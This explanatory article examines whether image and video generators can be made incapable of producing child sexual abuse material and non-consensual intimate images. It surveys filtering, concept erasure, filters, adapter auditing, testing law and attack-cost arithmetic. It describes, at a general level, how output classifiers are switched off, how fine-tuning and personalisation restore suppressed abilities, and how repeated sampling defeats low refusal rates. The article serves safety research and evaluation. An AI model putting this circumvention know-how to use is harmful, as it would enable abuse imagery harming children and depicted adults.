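# Can image and video generators be made incapable of producing prohibited content?

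## What is the difference between a model that refuses and a model that cannot?

An image or video generator is a program that produces pictures or clips, usually from a written description called a prompt. Photorealistic generators became widely available in 2022. People use them for art, graphics and recreation, but some use them to make prohibited content, which here means mainly child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and sexual images of real people made without their consent.

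A developer can leave a generator able to produce prohibited content and block requests for it, or try to build or alter the generator so that it can't produce the content however a request is worded. People say that a generator *refuses* when something blocks the request, though they use the word loosely, since a separate piece of software often does the blocking. *Incapable* is a much stronger word. In the strict sense, a model is incapable of producing something if getting it to do so would take about as much effort as building a comparable model. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that defences for publicly released models should aim for roughly that standard.

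Refusal and incapability can look the same to someone using a generator through a website, because either way no picture appears. The difference becomes apparent once someone can download the generator and change it.

### Inside a diffusion model

Most current generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Creţu and colleagues divide such a model into three parts. The *text encoder* turns the prompt into numbers. The *autoencoder* translates between full pictures and compressed versions called latents. The *denoising network* does the generating and works entirely on latents.

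To make a picture, the text encoder first encodes the prompt, and the program fills a latent with pure noise. The denoising network takes the latent and the encoded prompt and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The program subtracts some of the predicted noise and feeds the slightly cleaner latent back into the network. After dozens of rounds, the decoder half of the autoencoder expands the latent into pixels. The prompt influences the picture through *cross-attention*, a calculation inside the network that relates each region of the emerging picture to each piece of the prompt.

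In training, which runs in the other direction, developers compress a captioned picture, add a random amount of noise, and have the network predict that noise. The training program then adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, to reduce the squared error of the prediction.

Compression saves money. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the Stable Diffusion models, noted that the strongest diffusion models of the time worked directly on pixels and took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train, with much of that computation going into detail no viewer would notice. Even with compression, training all three parts from scratch is expensive, so developers commonly train only the denoising network and use ready-made versions of the other two. Removing certain pictures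 from the training set therefore changes what the denoising network learns, but the text encoder still represents the corresponding words exactly as before.

### Guidance

At each step the network in fact makes two predictions of the noise: a conditional one, using the prompt, and an unconditional one, with the prompt left blank. The program combines them:

guided prediction = unconditional prediction + *w* × (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction)

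The difference in the brackets is the prompt's contribution. With *w* at 0 the prompt has no effect, and with *w* at 1 the formula reduces to the plain conditional prediction. Above 1, it exaggerates the prompt's contribution. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), which introduced the technique, writes it as (1 + *w*) times the conditional prediction minus *w* times the unconditional one. This is the same formula, except that the paper's *w* is 1 lower. Ho and Salimans trained one network to make both predictions by blanking out the description at random during training. Stronger guidance gave them better-looking but less varied pictures.

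Guidance can also work in reverse, because a negative weight makes each step move away from whatever the prompt describes. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) used this to edit a finished model. The method keeps a frozen copy of the original, computes that copy's negatively guided prediction for an unwanted concept, and trains the new model to output that prediction whenever the concept comes up. The paper presented the result as something that a person with the weights could not circumvent, and much later research has tested that claim.

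### What a video model adds

A video model has the same three parts, with time as an extra dimension. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on a family of video models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an autoencoder that shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and time by a factor of four, with a separate slot for the first frame, so a clip of 81 frames becomes 21 compressed ones. Over about 50 steps, the denoising network works on all 21 at once so that a face or a jacket stays the same throughout the clip. *Count Once, Carry Through* (2026) explains that in the Wan models, one set of attention calculations relates patches of the video to one another across space and time, and another relates them to the text.

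Early Stable Diffusion used a network design called a U-Net. According to *InstructionCrafter* (2026), leading image and video models have moved to transformers, the architecture also used in language models. Many also predict a "velocity", the direct route from noise to picture, instead of the noise. Guidance works the same way on either prediction.

Wan's developers trained the video model first on still images and then on images and video together. Still images in a video model's training set can therefore teach it what things look like in video too.

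Many video models also accept pictures as input. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) notes that open models can animate a single reference photograph into a short clip. The newest models accept far more input. MAGI-2, which the Chinese company Sand.ai launched in November 2026, takes up to ten images, five video clips and five audio clips for a single generation, according to 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026). It went to the top of one widely used image-to-video ranking, and Sand.ai announced plans to release the model's weights.

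### Changing a finished model

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. It can adjust every weight but usually doesn't have to. The common shortcut is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes as a standard way to customise open-weight image models. LoRA freezes the large tables that hold the network's weights and learns a correction to each one, which is the product of two thin tables. The correction to a 1,000 by 1,000 table, which has a million entries, can be stored as two thin tables with 8,000 entries each. The result is an *adapter*, a small file that anyone can share separately and combine with the original model when generating.

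*Personalisation* is fine-tuning that teaches a model one particular person or object. Creţu and colleagues say it requires three to ten pictures of the subject, which for a person can be ordinary pictures. They found that with LoRA, either kind of adaptation typically takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor, and some web services now do it for people who cannot code. By contrast, Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data at 150,000 GPU-hours. The comparison is rough because the processors differ, but adaptation normally takes several orders of magnitude less than "effort close to that of building a comparable model".

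Some newer models need no extra training to work from a picture that the user attaches. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the developer's page for an image model with 32 billion parameters, advertises "character, object and style reference without additional training".

All of this depends on who holds the weights. With a *hosted model*, they stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can check both the requests users send and the pictures they get back. It can also decide whether to allow fine-tuning, which some providers sell as a service. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and alter them. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer can then no longer see what people do with the model and must rely on indirect signs such as download counts. Black Forest Labs concedes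 in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that nobody can withdraw every copy if someone discovers a weakness after release.

Open weights also make it harder to say which model has an ability. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes sharing sites where users combine base models, fine-tuned variants and adapters before anyone has inspected an output. Mai and colleagues give the example of a seized device holding several components that can generate abusive images together, though none can do so alone.

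### Where a safeguard can sit

*SafeGuider* (2025) sorts defences into external ones, which surround the model, and internal ones, which change its parameters. A person with the weights can run the model without the external defences, but would have to alter the parameters to remove the internal ones.

| Safeguard | How it works | What a holder of the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Separate software checks the request before generation | Leave it out |
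| Output filter | Separate software checks the finished picture and withholds it | Leave it out |
| Trained-in suppression | Further training or editing steers the model away from a concept | Cannot leave it out, but can try to get round it or train it away |
| Missing training data | The developer removed the material before training | Cannot leave it out, but can try to add the material by fine-tuning |

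Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 with a classifier that blocked sexual images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone who downloaded the system could trivially switch the classifier off. Doing so didn't change the model, which could already produce sexual images, because the classifier only checked images after the model had generated them.

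Licence terms are another external layer, but sources disagree about whether they can be enforced. Kamachee and colleagues consider usage terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model. Black Forest Labs calls its licences enforceable. They require filters or manual review, and the company may spot-check known deployers. Both views can be right, depending on the user. A licence gives the developer some hold over a business that runs a public service on the model, because the business can be identified, but very little over someone generating images at home, whom the developer cannot see.

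FLUX.2 [dev] combines all the layers. Black Forest Labs filtered the training data for sexual content and known CSAM, fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, and shipped filters for prompts and outputs. It also paid an outside firm, Cinder, to attack the FLUX.2 models and their competitors with nearly 4,000 prompts. The company reports more than ten times fewer vulnerabilities than in other popular open-weight models, and 77 to 98 percent fewer than in its own earlier versions. These differences are large, but they describe the models as shipped. The company acknowledges that the tests could not directly measure what happens after fine-tuning or with adapters, though it expects its safeguards to make such changes harder. The figures are therefore good evidence that the models refuse, but only weak evidence that they cannot produce prohibited content.

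A further difficulty with suppression is that an image model does not refuse in words but draws something else. Cinder's labellers had to record whether a model had ignored the prompt, cropped the picture or obscured part of it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a model will draw something coherent even for a meaningless string of letters. A harmless picture in answer to a prohibited request may therefore mean either that the knowledge is gone or only that the model now avoids using it.

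On a hosted model, the provider can run all of these layers at once and repair them when they fail, but hosting does not guarantee that it will. In late December 2025, users of the hosted image editor in xAI's Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to a count that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

### Two kinds of prohibited content

CSAM and non-consensual sexual images of adults, which the literature calls non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), require different things of a generator. Mai and colleagues define NCII by the person shown, who must be a real, identifiable adult who did not consent. Consent is irrelevant to whether an image is CSAM, and some legal definitions of CSAM include images of wholly invented children.

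When the child is invented and the user supplies only words, everything in the picture comes from the model, so the developer has something to remove. Removing CSAM from the training data is not enough, because a model can combine things it never saw together (*composition*). Creţu and colleagues warn that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and, separately, on adult sexual content may be able to combine them without having seen any abusive image. The developer has to remove at least one of the two, but both also appear in lawful pictures.

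To produce a sexual image of a real adult, a model only has to supply the body and the scene. The user can supply the likeness, either through an adapter trained on a few photographs or as a reference picture attached to the request. Filtering the training data cannot remove a face that the user adds after training. Consent is also not visible in the image, and the same image might be lawful if the person had agreed to it. To make a model incapable of producing the prohibited images, a developer would have to remove sexual imagery of adults altogether or stop the model from reproducing likenesses that users supply, which is a feature developers advertise.

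The user can supply a real child's likeness in the same way, and *Evaluation without Generation* reports that offenders have fine-tuned models to target particular children. According to Kamachee and colleagues, misuse of the first open image models in 2022 mostly targeted celebrities, whom the models could already depict. Personalisation tools then made it possible to target anyone with a few photographs online.

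## How could anyone show that a model is incapable?

One picture is enough to show that a model can produce something, but showing that it can't is much harder, because a tester who has failed a thousand times may just not have found the right prompt. Creţu and colleagues gave the claim that a model is incapable a precise meaning, using an idea from cryptography, where researchers define security as a game and call a system secure if the attacker almost never wins.

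### The security game

The player is an *adversary*, someone who wants prohibited content from a particular model. The adversary chooses a way of adapting the model and a way of picking prompts and starting noise. The game then has four steps:

1. The adversary adapts the model, for instance by fine-tuning it. Leaving it unchanged also counts, so the game covers people who only type prompts.
2. The adversary draws a prompt and some starting noise.
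3. The adapted model turns them into a picture.
4. A labelling function checks whether the picture has the properties the adversary wanted. If it does, the adversary wins.

The labels can be as simple as "CSAM" and "not CSAM", or they can require photorealism, a certain age or the likeness of a particular child. A model that is easy to beat under the simple labels may be hard to beat under the stricter ones. For non-consensual images of adults, the function would have to detect sexual content and a specific person's likeness, since consent isn't visible in a picture. These judgements are hard to automate, and Creţu and colleagues used human labellers for most of theirs.

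Ideally, a developer would show that no adversary could ever get the model to produce prohibited content. Nobody can prove this mathematically because there is no good enough theory of what image models can do. Exhaustive testing is also infeasible because it would mean trying every prompt with every possible pattern of noise, and repeating this for every way of adapting the model.

Adversaries can't try everything either, though. This lets Creţu and colleagues replace "impossible" with "too expensive".

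### Incapability as a cost

Their condition for security against a given adversary is:

t1 + t2 × Q ≥ t_max

Here t1 is the time it takes to adapt the model, and t2 is the time it takes to generate and check one picture. Q is the number of pictures the adversary must generate to have a good chance, say 95 percent, of at least one win. The developer chooses t_max, the time an adversary should have to spend, which is 20 years in the paper's example.

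Q depends on *r*, the chance that any single picture wins. One picture fails with probability 1 − *r*, so *n* independent pictures all fail with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The chance of at least one win in *n* tries is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, and Q is the smallest *n* that makes this at least 95 percent.

| Chance of a win per picture | Pictures needed for a 95 percent chance | Time at two seconds a picture |
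|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 11 | 22 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | under 17 hours |
| 1 in 105 million | about 315 million | about 20 years |

Even if a model produces a prohibited picture only once in 10,000 attempts, someone who leaves one computer running overnight will probably get one. Ten computers would cut the wait to under two hours.

By the same arithmetic, a tester has to generate 29,956 pictures and see no wins to conclude with 95 percent confidence that *r* is below 1 in 10,000. Even zero wins on the nearly 4,000 prompts in Cinder's test of FLUX.2 would rule out only success rates above roughly 1 in 1,300. Ruling out rates above 1 in 105 million would take as much computing as the 20-year attack.

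The value of *r* depends on both the model and the tester's strategy, so a low value may only mean that the strategy was poor, and more computing doesn't fix that. The formula also assumes that the adversary learns nothing from failed attempts, but real people do learn from them. A successful attack therefore sets an upper limit on how secure a model is, but a failed one sets a lower limit only against that particular strategy.

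### Why open and hosted models need different defences

t1 is very low for an open-weight model. In experiments by Creţu and colleagues, fine-tuning took 16 minutes on one graphics processor and personalisation took 36.

If a developer gets *r* down to 1 in 105 million for the model as released, the model meets the 20-year standard against someone who only types prompts. But if 16 minutes of fine-tuning raises *r* back to 1 in 4, the whole attack takes 16 minutes and 22 seconds. A high Q on the released version gives little protection if t1 is low, which is why Creţu and colleagues want defences for open-weight models to bring t1 close to t_max. That means making adaptation about as hard as training from scratch, which is the strict sense of "incapable".

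Users normally can't change a hosted model's weights, so t1 is zero and the effort of an attack depends entirely on the number of tries. Defences should therefore make Q very large. The provider also has an advantage that the formula doesn't include, because it can notice an account that sends thousands of suspicious requests and close it long before the 29,956th. A provider that sells fine-tuning loses some of this advantage, because its customers can then adapt the model too.

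### Testing with a harmless stand-in

To measure *r* for CSAM, a researcher would have to try to make CSAM. *Evaluation without Generation* notes that even a failed attempt is illegal in the United States and elsewhere, whatever the reason for it. AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, describes the same obstacle in the UK, where the law made creating or possessing CSAM illegal in all contexts. Developers and child protection organisations therefore could not test models directly, and most companies relied instead on "indirect and imperfect methods".

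One such method tests a *proxy concept*, a harmless stand-in for the illegal one. Creţu and colleagues used "child wearing glasses", with glasses in place of sexual conduct. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take that person for a child. They trained pairs of models, one on all the data and one on the same data with images of children filtered out. They kept everything else as similar as they could, including the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so a difference in Q within a pair should come from the filtering.

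Such an experiment tests a mechanism, namely whether a model can still produce a combination after the developer has removed most examples of one ingredient. A defence that fails this test gives little reason for confidence about CSAM, because the same mechanism could produce it. (The filtered models did fail, needing at most 12 prompts.)

A defence that passed would prove much less. Glasses are a small object on a face and appear in many ordinary photographs of children, whereas abusive images involve the whole body and are absent from a properly cleaned training set. The number of prompts needed for the proxy is therefore a poor estimate of the number needed for CSAM. The comparison within each pair is probably a better guide, but nobody can check this without the illegal test that the proxy was meant to avoid.

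### Auditing without generating anything

Another approach is to look inside the model instead of at its pictures. A July 2026 press release, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (2026), announced that researchers from MIT and the child safety nonprofit Thorn, among others, could identify models specialised for CSAM with "100 percent accuracy" without generating an image. The research behind it, *Evaluation without Generation*, makes a narrower claim.

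The method, called Gaussian probing, examines adapters. The auditor attaches an adapter to its base model and feeds in random noise with no prompt. As the network removes noise over many steps, the auditor records the activity of selected internal layers, but never decodes the result into a picture. The auditor then averages these recordings over all the steps, and usually over hundreds of noise samples, to get a numerical fingerprint of how the adapter changes the model's computation. A simple classifier, trained on adapters whose content is known, sorts the fingerprints.

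Reading the adapter's weights directly would take less computation, but the researchers found that a classifier that does this can rely on the wrong signal. Among roughly a thousand publicly shared adapters, those for adult sexual content tended to make larger changes to the base model, and the classifier was apparently relying on the size of those changes. The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When they removed the size differences, the weight-reading classifier's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

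The main test used adapters that offenders had specialised for CSAM and that authorised organisations kept in their custody. There were 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for the larger SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Gaussian probing detected all of them. It also wrongly flagged some harmless adapters. The highest false-positive rate was 4.21 percent, on FLUX.1-dev, where computing and security constraints had limited the researchers to four noise samples, compared with 512 on the other two models.

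These are good results from small samples. By the same formula, the true miss rate could be as high as 15 percent after catching 18 out of 18, and about 4 percent after catching 74 out of 74. False alarms matter more at the scale of a sharing platform. Civitai, one of the largest, reports that users train hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a month. At the FLUX.1-dev rate, every 100,000 harmless adapters would produce about 4,200 false flags, and an American moderator couldn't lawfully check any of them by generating a picture. The researchers say their results show that the groups can be separated, but they decline to claim near-perfect detection in real use.

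A bigger limitation is that, in the experiments, the method detected only whether someone had trained an *adapter* directly on CSAM. In the press release, lead author Vinith Suriyakumar describes it more broadly, as a way to "actually test whether a model is capable of generating CSAM". The method doesn't cover abilities that emerge when users combine several adapters or merge models, and the researchers leave open whether anything similar would work on a base model alone. An adapter that passes may still be used with a base model that can produce CSAM without it.

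*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, which AISI researchers published the same month, goes further in avoiding illegal material because its method doesn't run the model at all. For each correction that an adapter makes to the weights, the researchers calculate the direction in which it pushes the network's output most strongly (the leading left singular vector). Rescaling the adapter doesn't change this direction, so the method avoids the weakness that the MIT team had found in cruder ways of reading weights.

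The AISI researchers trained their classifier only on harmless adapters, using the apparent age of synthetic faces as the proxy. It distinguished adapters trained on faces of children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993. They also tested it on 270 adapters trained on mixtures of adult and child faces, and its score for "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces. On 627 adapters unrelated to age, it made no confident misclassifications.

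But this classifier detects children, and people train adapters on pictures of children for innocent purposes such as family portraits. The researchers never tested it on an adapter that combined children with sexual content, and they warn that success on harmless proxies doesn't guarantee success on prohibited content. They also withheld details of two evasion techniques that had worked moderately well. The AISI team therefore had thousands of adapters but only a proxy for the target, whereas the MIT team had a small number of examples of the target itself.

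Both methods could be very useful to a platform deciding which uploads to block, but they can't certify a base model as incapable, because they check for signs that someone has added an ability.

### Where the law permits testing

The United Kingdom has gone furthest towards allowing direct tests. In its November 2025 announcement of the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government acknowledged that criminal liability was preventing developers from safety-testing their models. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 now allows the responsible minister to create defences for people authorised to test technology. They could investigate whether a tool had been made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. The offences covered include making indecent images of children and creating fake intimate images of adults, the two main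 kinds of prohibited content. According to a government factsheet, the Act could also let organisations possess generators that offenders have optimised for abuse.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it cannot protect anyone until the Secretary of State makes regulations, which Parliament has to approve in draft (*Delegated powers memorandum*, 2025). The government does not appear to have made any by early December 2026. If it has not, a British developer who tried to generate CSAM as a safety test would still have no defence under the scheme. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, under strict conditions that AISI and the Home Office are to design in consultation with outside experts.

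In the European Union, new prohibitions on AI systems that generate CSAM began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from the international association of abuse-reporting hotlines, the rules recognise a limited "without right" defence, which can cover authorised testing and certain criminal investigations. The defence depends on national law, so a laboratory in one member state may be allowed to run a test that would be a crime in another. The United States had no comparable allowance as of July 2026, when the MIT press release described generating CSAM as illegal there for any purpose.

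Authorised testing would remove the need for a proxy, because testers could measure *r* on the prohibited content itself. They wouldn't necessarily have to produce much of it, since one success is enough to show that a model isn't incapable. If testers may only send prompts to an open-weight model as released, they will learn about Q but not t1. To learn about t1, they must also be allowed to fine-tune the model. Section 111 looks broad enough to allow fine-tuning, since it covers activities "in connection with" testing whether a technology may be used to create prohibited material, but the regulations could still rule it out.

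## Does filtering the training data remove the ability?

Filtering the training data is the most direct way to try to make a generator incapable of producing prohibited content, because the model never learns from the material that is removed. Whether this works depends on how much the developer removes and on what the model can still produce by combining what it learns from the rest.

### Two early attempts

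*GLIDE* (2021) describes a version of an early text-to-image model trained on data from which its developers had filtered out people. According to Creţu and colleagues, the developers then couldn't get it to draw people at all, whether the request was harmful or harmless. A model that can't draw people can't produce either kind of prohibited content from a prompt, so the filtering worked as a defence against prompting. It also made the model far less general than any commercial or open model now in use. The model even drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol, which nobody had filtered out, less faithfully than a comparison model did. *GLIDE* attributes this to the smaller dataset.

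Stable Diffusion 2 used a narrower filter, which kept images of people but removed images that scored high for explicit content. Researchers including Gandikota and colleagues later showed that the finished models could still produce sexually explicit pictures. The cause is hard to determine from the outside. The scoring may have missed too many explicit images, or the model may have combined elements of images that were rightly kept. Creţu and colleagues criticize developers in this period for filtering by rule of thumb without defining what they were trying to remove, which makes such failures difficult to diagnose. Controlled experiments that could distinguish between the two explanations came only later.

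### Why removing the illegal images is not enough

Much of an image generator's usefulness comes from combining things it learned separately. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked their models for dogs made of materials such as bronze or moss, which were rare in the training pictures of dogs. A model that had seen those materials on other objects could combine them with dogs and did best, scoring 0.77 for similarity to a reference picture. A model trained almost entirely on dogs scored 0.69.

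The same ability defeats a filter that removes only CSAM, so the developer has to remove either all depictions of children or all sexual content. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove depictions of children, because "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define, which makes it hard to build a detector for it. They included paintings, sculptures and partial views of a child's body, since a model could learn from those what it had not learned from photographs.

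Thorn, a child safety organisation, and All Tech Is Human similarly recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have pledged to follow their recommendations. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports Creţu's complaint that many companies publicly support such measures without revealing which ones they use or how well they work.

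For sexual images of real adults, where the user can supply the likeness, the only ingredient worth filtering is sexual imagery itself.

A model trained on too few concepts can't combine them into much else. Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained a model on 131 of 1,000 categories, mostly dog-related, then prompted it with descriptions of things from the other 869 without naming them. A classifier recognised the intended thing in 2.8 percent of the pictures, compared with 32.3 percent for a model trained on all the categories. The people-free model fits this pattern. But a commercial generator is supposed to know nearly every concept, and any filter people would want to use can remove only a few.

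### How unsafe images in the training set affect the output

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured the effect of different amounts of filtering. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model repeatedly, changing only the training pictures. An automatic classifier called LlavaGuard had flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million pictures in the original set, or 1.2 percent, as unsafe, a label that covered nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence, hate and weapons. One training set left out every flagged picture, another was the original, and two more repeated flagged pictures until these made up 5 and 9.6 percent of the total.

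Each model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. Many of the adversarial prompts came from sites where people share prompts they have used. The classifier LlavaGuard rated the images for safety, and three other classifiers checked them.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Adversarial prompts only | Safe prompts only | Tries for a 95 percent chance |
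|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% | 15 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 12 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% | 9 |

The last column applies the formula from the security game to the adversarial prompts. Removing every flagged picture from the original set raises the number of tries from 12 to 15. This shows that unsafe training images cause some of the unsafe output, but three extra tries would hardly slow anyone down.

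Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to the results from seven training sets, with *p* as the unsafe percentage of the training images:

unsafe outputs (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + *p*^1.16)

The fraction equals one half at *p* = 1.2, so at the original dataset's level of contamination, unsafe images already have about half of their maximum effect on the model. When the share of unsafe images is high, halving it achieves little (going from 9.6 to 5 percent lowers the output by less than one point). Most of the benefit comes from removing the last percent or so. The curve summarizes seven data points and shouldn't be trusted much beyond them.

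The share of unsafe pictures in the training set mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 flagged pictures into a set of one million instead of eight million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. When they shrank the set to one million but kept the unsafe share at 1.2 percent, the rate was 21.5 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the original. The pattern broke down only at 100,000 pictures, where the rate was 23.5 percent. They also trained one model for twice as long on a set with 0.6 percent unsafe pictures, so it saw each one twice as often, and its rate barely moved, from 18.4 to 18.8 percent. That was a single run, and the researchers limit their claim about proportion to a fixed amount of training.

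Some kinds of unsafe picture also affected the model much more than others. Weapons made up 37.5 percent of the flagged images but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that the original contamination added, while nudity made up 27.9 percent and accounted for 1.8 points. Of the nine categories, nudity and sexual content followed the training data most closely, and hate and self-harm hardly followed it. A plausible reason is that a model has to learn what a naked body looks like from pictures, but can make a hateful scene out of ordinary objects and people. This is mildly encouraging, because both kinds of prohibited content involve sexual imagery. But LlavaGuard still found nudity in 271 of the 10,000 pictures from the model trained on fully filtered data, down from 454.

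When given safe prompts, every model produced unsafe pictures about 1 percent of the time, which is roughly the level of classifier noise. Ordinary users and developers who tested only with ordinary requests would notice no difference between the cleanest model and the dirtiest.

### What the remaining 16.6 percent consists of

Of the images produced by a model trained on no flagged images, 16.6 percent were unsafe, whereas a simple view of filtering would predict hardly any. This result could be an artefact, so Friedrich and colleagues examined the most likely explanations in a revised version of the paper.

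LlavaGuard might have missed many unsafe pictures. To check, the researchers kept a picture only if LlavaGuard and three other classifiers all passed it, which discarded another 14.7 percent of the set, and trained the model again from scratch. Unsafe outputs fell to 13.6 percent, so missed images seem to explain about three percentage points of the unsafe output rate that remained after ordinary filtering. That may be an overestimate, because the difference between the strict and ordinary filters was only 1.5 points when the model was trained on two smaller sets of equal size. At least two of the other three classifiers flagged just 1 percent of the pictures that LlavaGuard had passed.

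The training pictures were also made by other image generators, and a model trained on them might have inherited some oddity. A model trained on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, filtered in the same way, produced more unsafe outputs, 23.1 percent compared with 16.6 percent. Since most commercial models learn from real pictures, the higher rate may be closer to what a developer should expect.

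Classifier error is harder to dismiss. The four classifiers' estimates of the filtered model's rate ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 percent. In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues reported that the other three agreed with LlavaGuard on only 62 to 70 percent of a shared subset of training images. Agreement was at least 87.5 percent on the pictures LlavaGuard had passed, so the disputes were probably mostly about pictures it had flagged. Chance also mattered, since retraining the filtered model and redrawing the pictures with different random starting points gave rates from 11.4 to 20.1 percent. The exact height of the floor is therefore quite uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists, because every classifier found one and only about 1 percent of ordinary pictures trigger false alarms.

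The text encoder had a large effect. The researchers had used a ready-made encoder that learned from its own web data, which nobody had filtered for this purpose. When they replaced it with SafeCLIP, an encoder whose makers had trained it to unlearn unsafe meanings, the filtered model's rate fell to 9.6 percent. SafeCLIP with *unfiltered* pictures gave 13.0 percent, which is lower than the original encoder with filtered ones. In this experiment, then, changing the encoder did more than filtering the pictures. (Part of the gain came from using a CLIP encoder at all, since ordinary CLIP with filtered pictures gave 14.7 percent.)

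Friedrich and colleagues at first attributed the floor to the text encoder. In the revised version, they found a direction in the encoder's output that distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones, and removed it during generation. The rate didn't fall (it went from 15.6 to 16.8 percent, within the margin of error), so they now attribute most of the floor to the denoising network and its ability to compose unsafe pictures from safe parts. This is an argument by elimination, and removing one direction is a fairly weak test of what an encoder contributes. Still, composition best explains why the floor persists under strict filtering.

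Whether the filtered model produces an unsafe picture also varies between attempts at the same prompt. The researchers ran 256 prompts through the model 16 times each. It never produced an unsafe picture for 57 percent of the prompts, always did for 2 percent, and sometimes did for about 40 percent. Someone who fails with a prompt in that last group can run it again.

Further training undid much of the benefit. The researchers fine-tuned all their models on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe. The filtered model's share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, above the unfiltered model's 20.6 percent before fine-tuning. The unfiltered model's share rose to 26.6 percent, so filtering still helped a little. Developers routinely fine-tune models this way before release, so the increase did not require an attack. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning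 makes the model better at drawing everything, including unsafe pictures.

### Rising rates in public models

Friedrich and colleagues used the same prompts to compare 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe outputs rose by about six percentage points a year, with a lot of scatter around the trend (the rank correlation with release date was 0.58). Hate and self-harm content rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat.

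The comparison can't show that developers have become careless, because newer models follow prompts more closely and draw more realistically, which raises the measured rate even if the safeguards are just as good. The rate for nudity stayed flat, as one would expect if developers filter sexual content and leave the other categories mostly alone. A developer that concentrates on illegal material could also block it well and still score badly on a test that counts weapons and disasters.

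The lead author, Felix Friedrich, is affiliated with Black Forest Labs, which also provided computing resources, and the comparison includes several of the company's FLUX models. This calls for some caution about the gentler reading of the trend, and perhaps about the finding that filtering does not reduce quality, since both favor a company that sells filtered models. The central result is much less favorable to the company. Researchers can request the models, images and annotations to check the work.

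None of this directly measures CSAM or non-consensual imagery. Friedrich and colleagues did not train or test on illegal content, and they warn against treating their figures as evidence that any particular model produces it.

### Removing children from the training data

Creţu and colleagues tested a filter that removes every picture of a child, which composition seems to call for. They first compared more than 20 automatic methods of finding these pictures, using 12,000 hand-labelled pictures from two public collections. Some methods estimated age from faces, some answered questions about the picture, and others used only the caption. On the first collection, the best caption-only method found 59 percent of the pictures with children, the best image-only method found 88 percent, and the best method overall, which combined the two, found 94 percent.

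If a commercial training set has two billion pictures and 7 percent of them show children, a detector that misses 6 percent of those will leave more than eight million in the set.

The researchers then trained their filtered and unfiltered models from scratch on each collection. The smaller collection had 2.3 million pictures and the larger 34 million, all with human faces. A generated picture counted as a success if a paid rater was at least slightly confident that it showed the proxy, a child wearing glasses.

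Filtering made an adversary less likely to succeed, but not by much in practice. With manually written prompts, an adversary would need 12 tries on the filtered model trained on the smaller collection and 9 on the one trained on the larger. Automatically improved prompts reduced this to 9 and 7. Koltermann estimates that the filter adds up to 10 tries. At a few seconds per try, this delays an adversary by less than a minute.

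Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to do even worse on the far larger datasets that companies use, because the same detector will miss more pictures of children. But if the proportion of such pictures matters more than their number, as Friedrich and colleagues found, a larger dataset need not be worse by itself. The comparison between Creţu and colleagues' two collections appears to support their expectation, but it can't show whether number or proportion matters more, because the collections differ in both. After filtering, the smaller one still contained an estimated 9,800 pictures of children, or about 0.6 percent of what remained, while the larger one contained about 519,000, or 2 percent. The difference is partly due to the detector used on the larger collection, which was cheaper than the best available and found only 87 percent of the children there.

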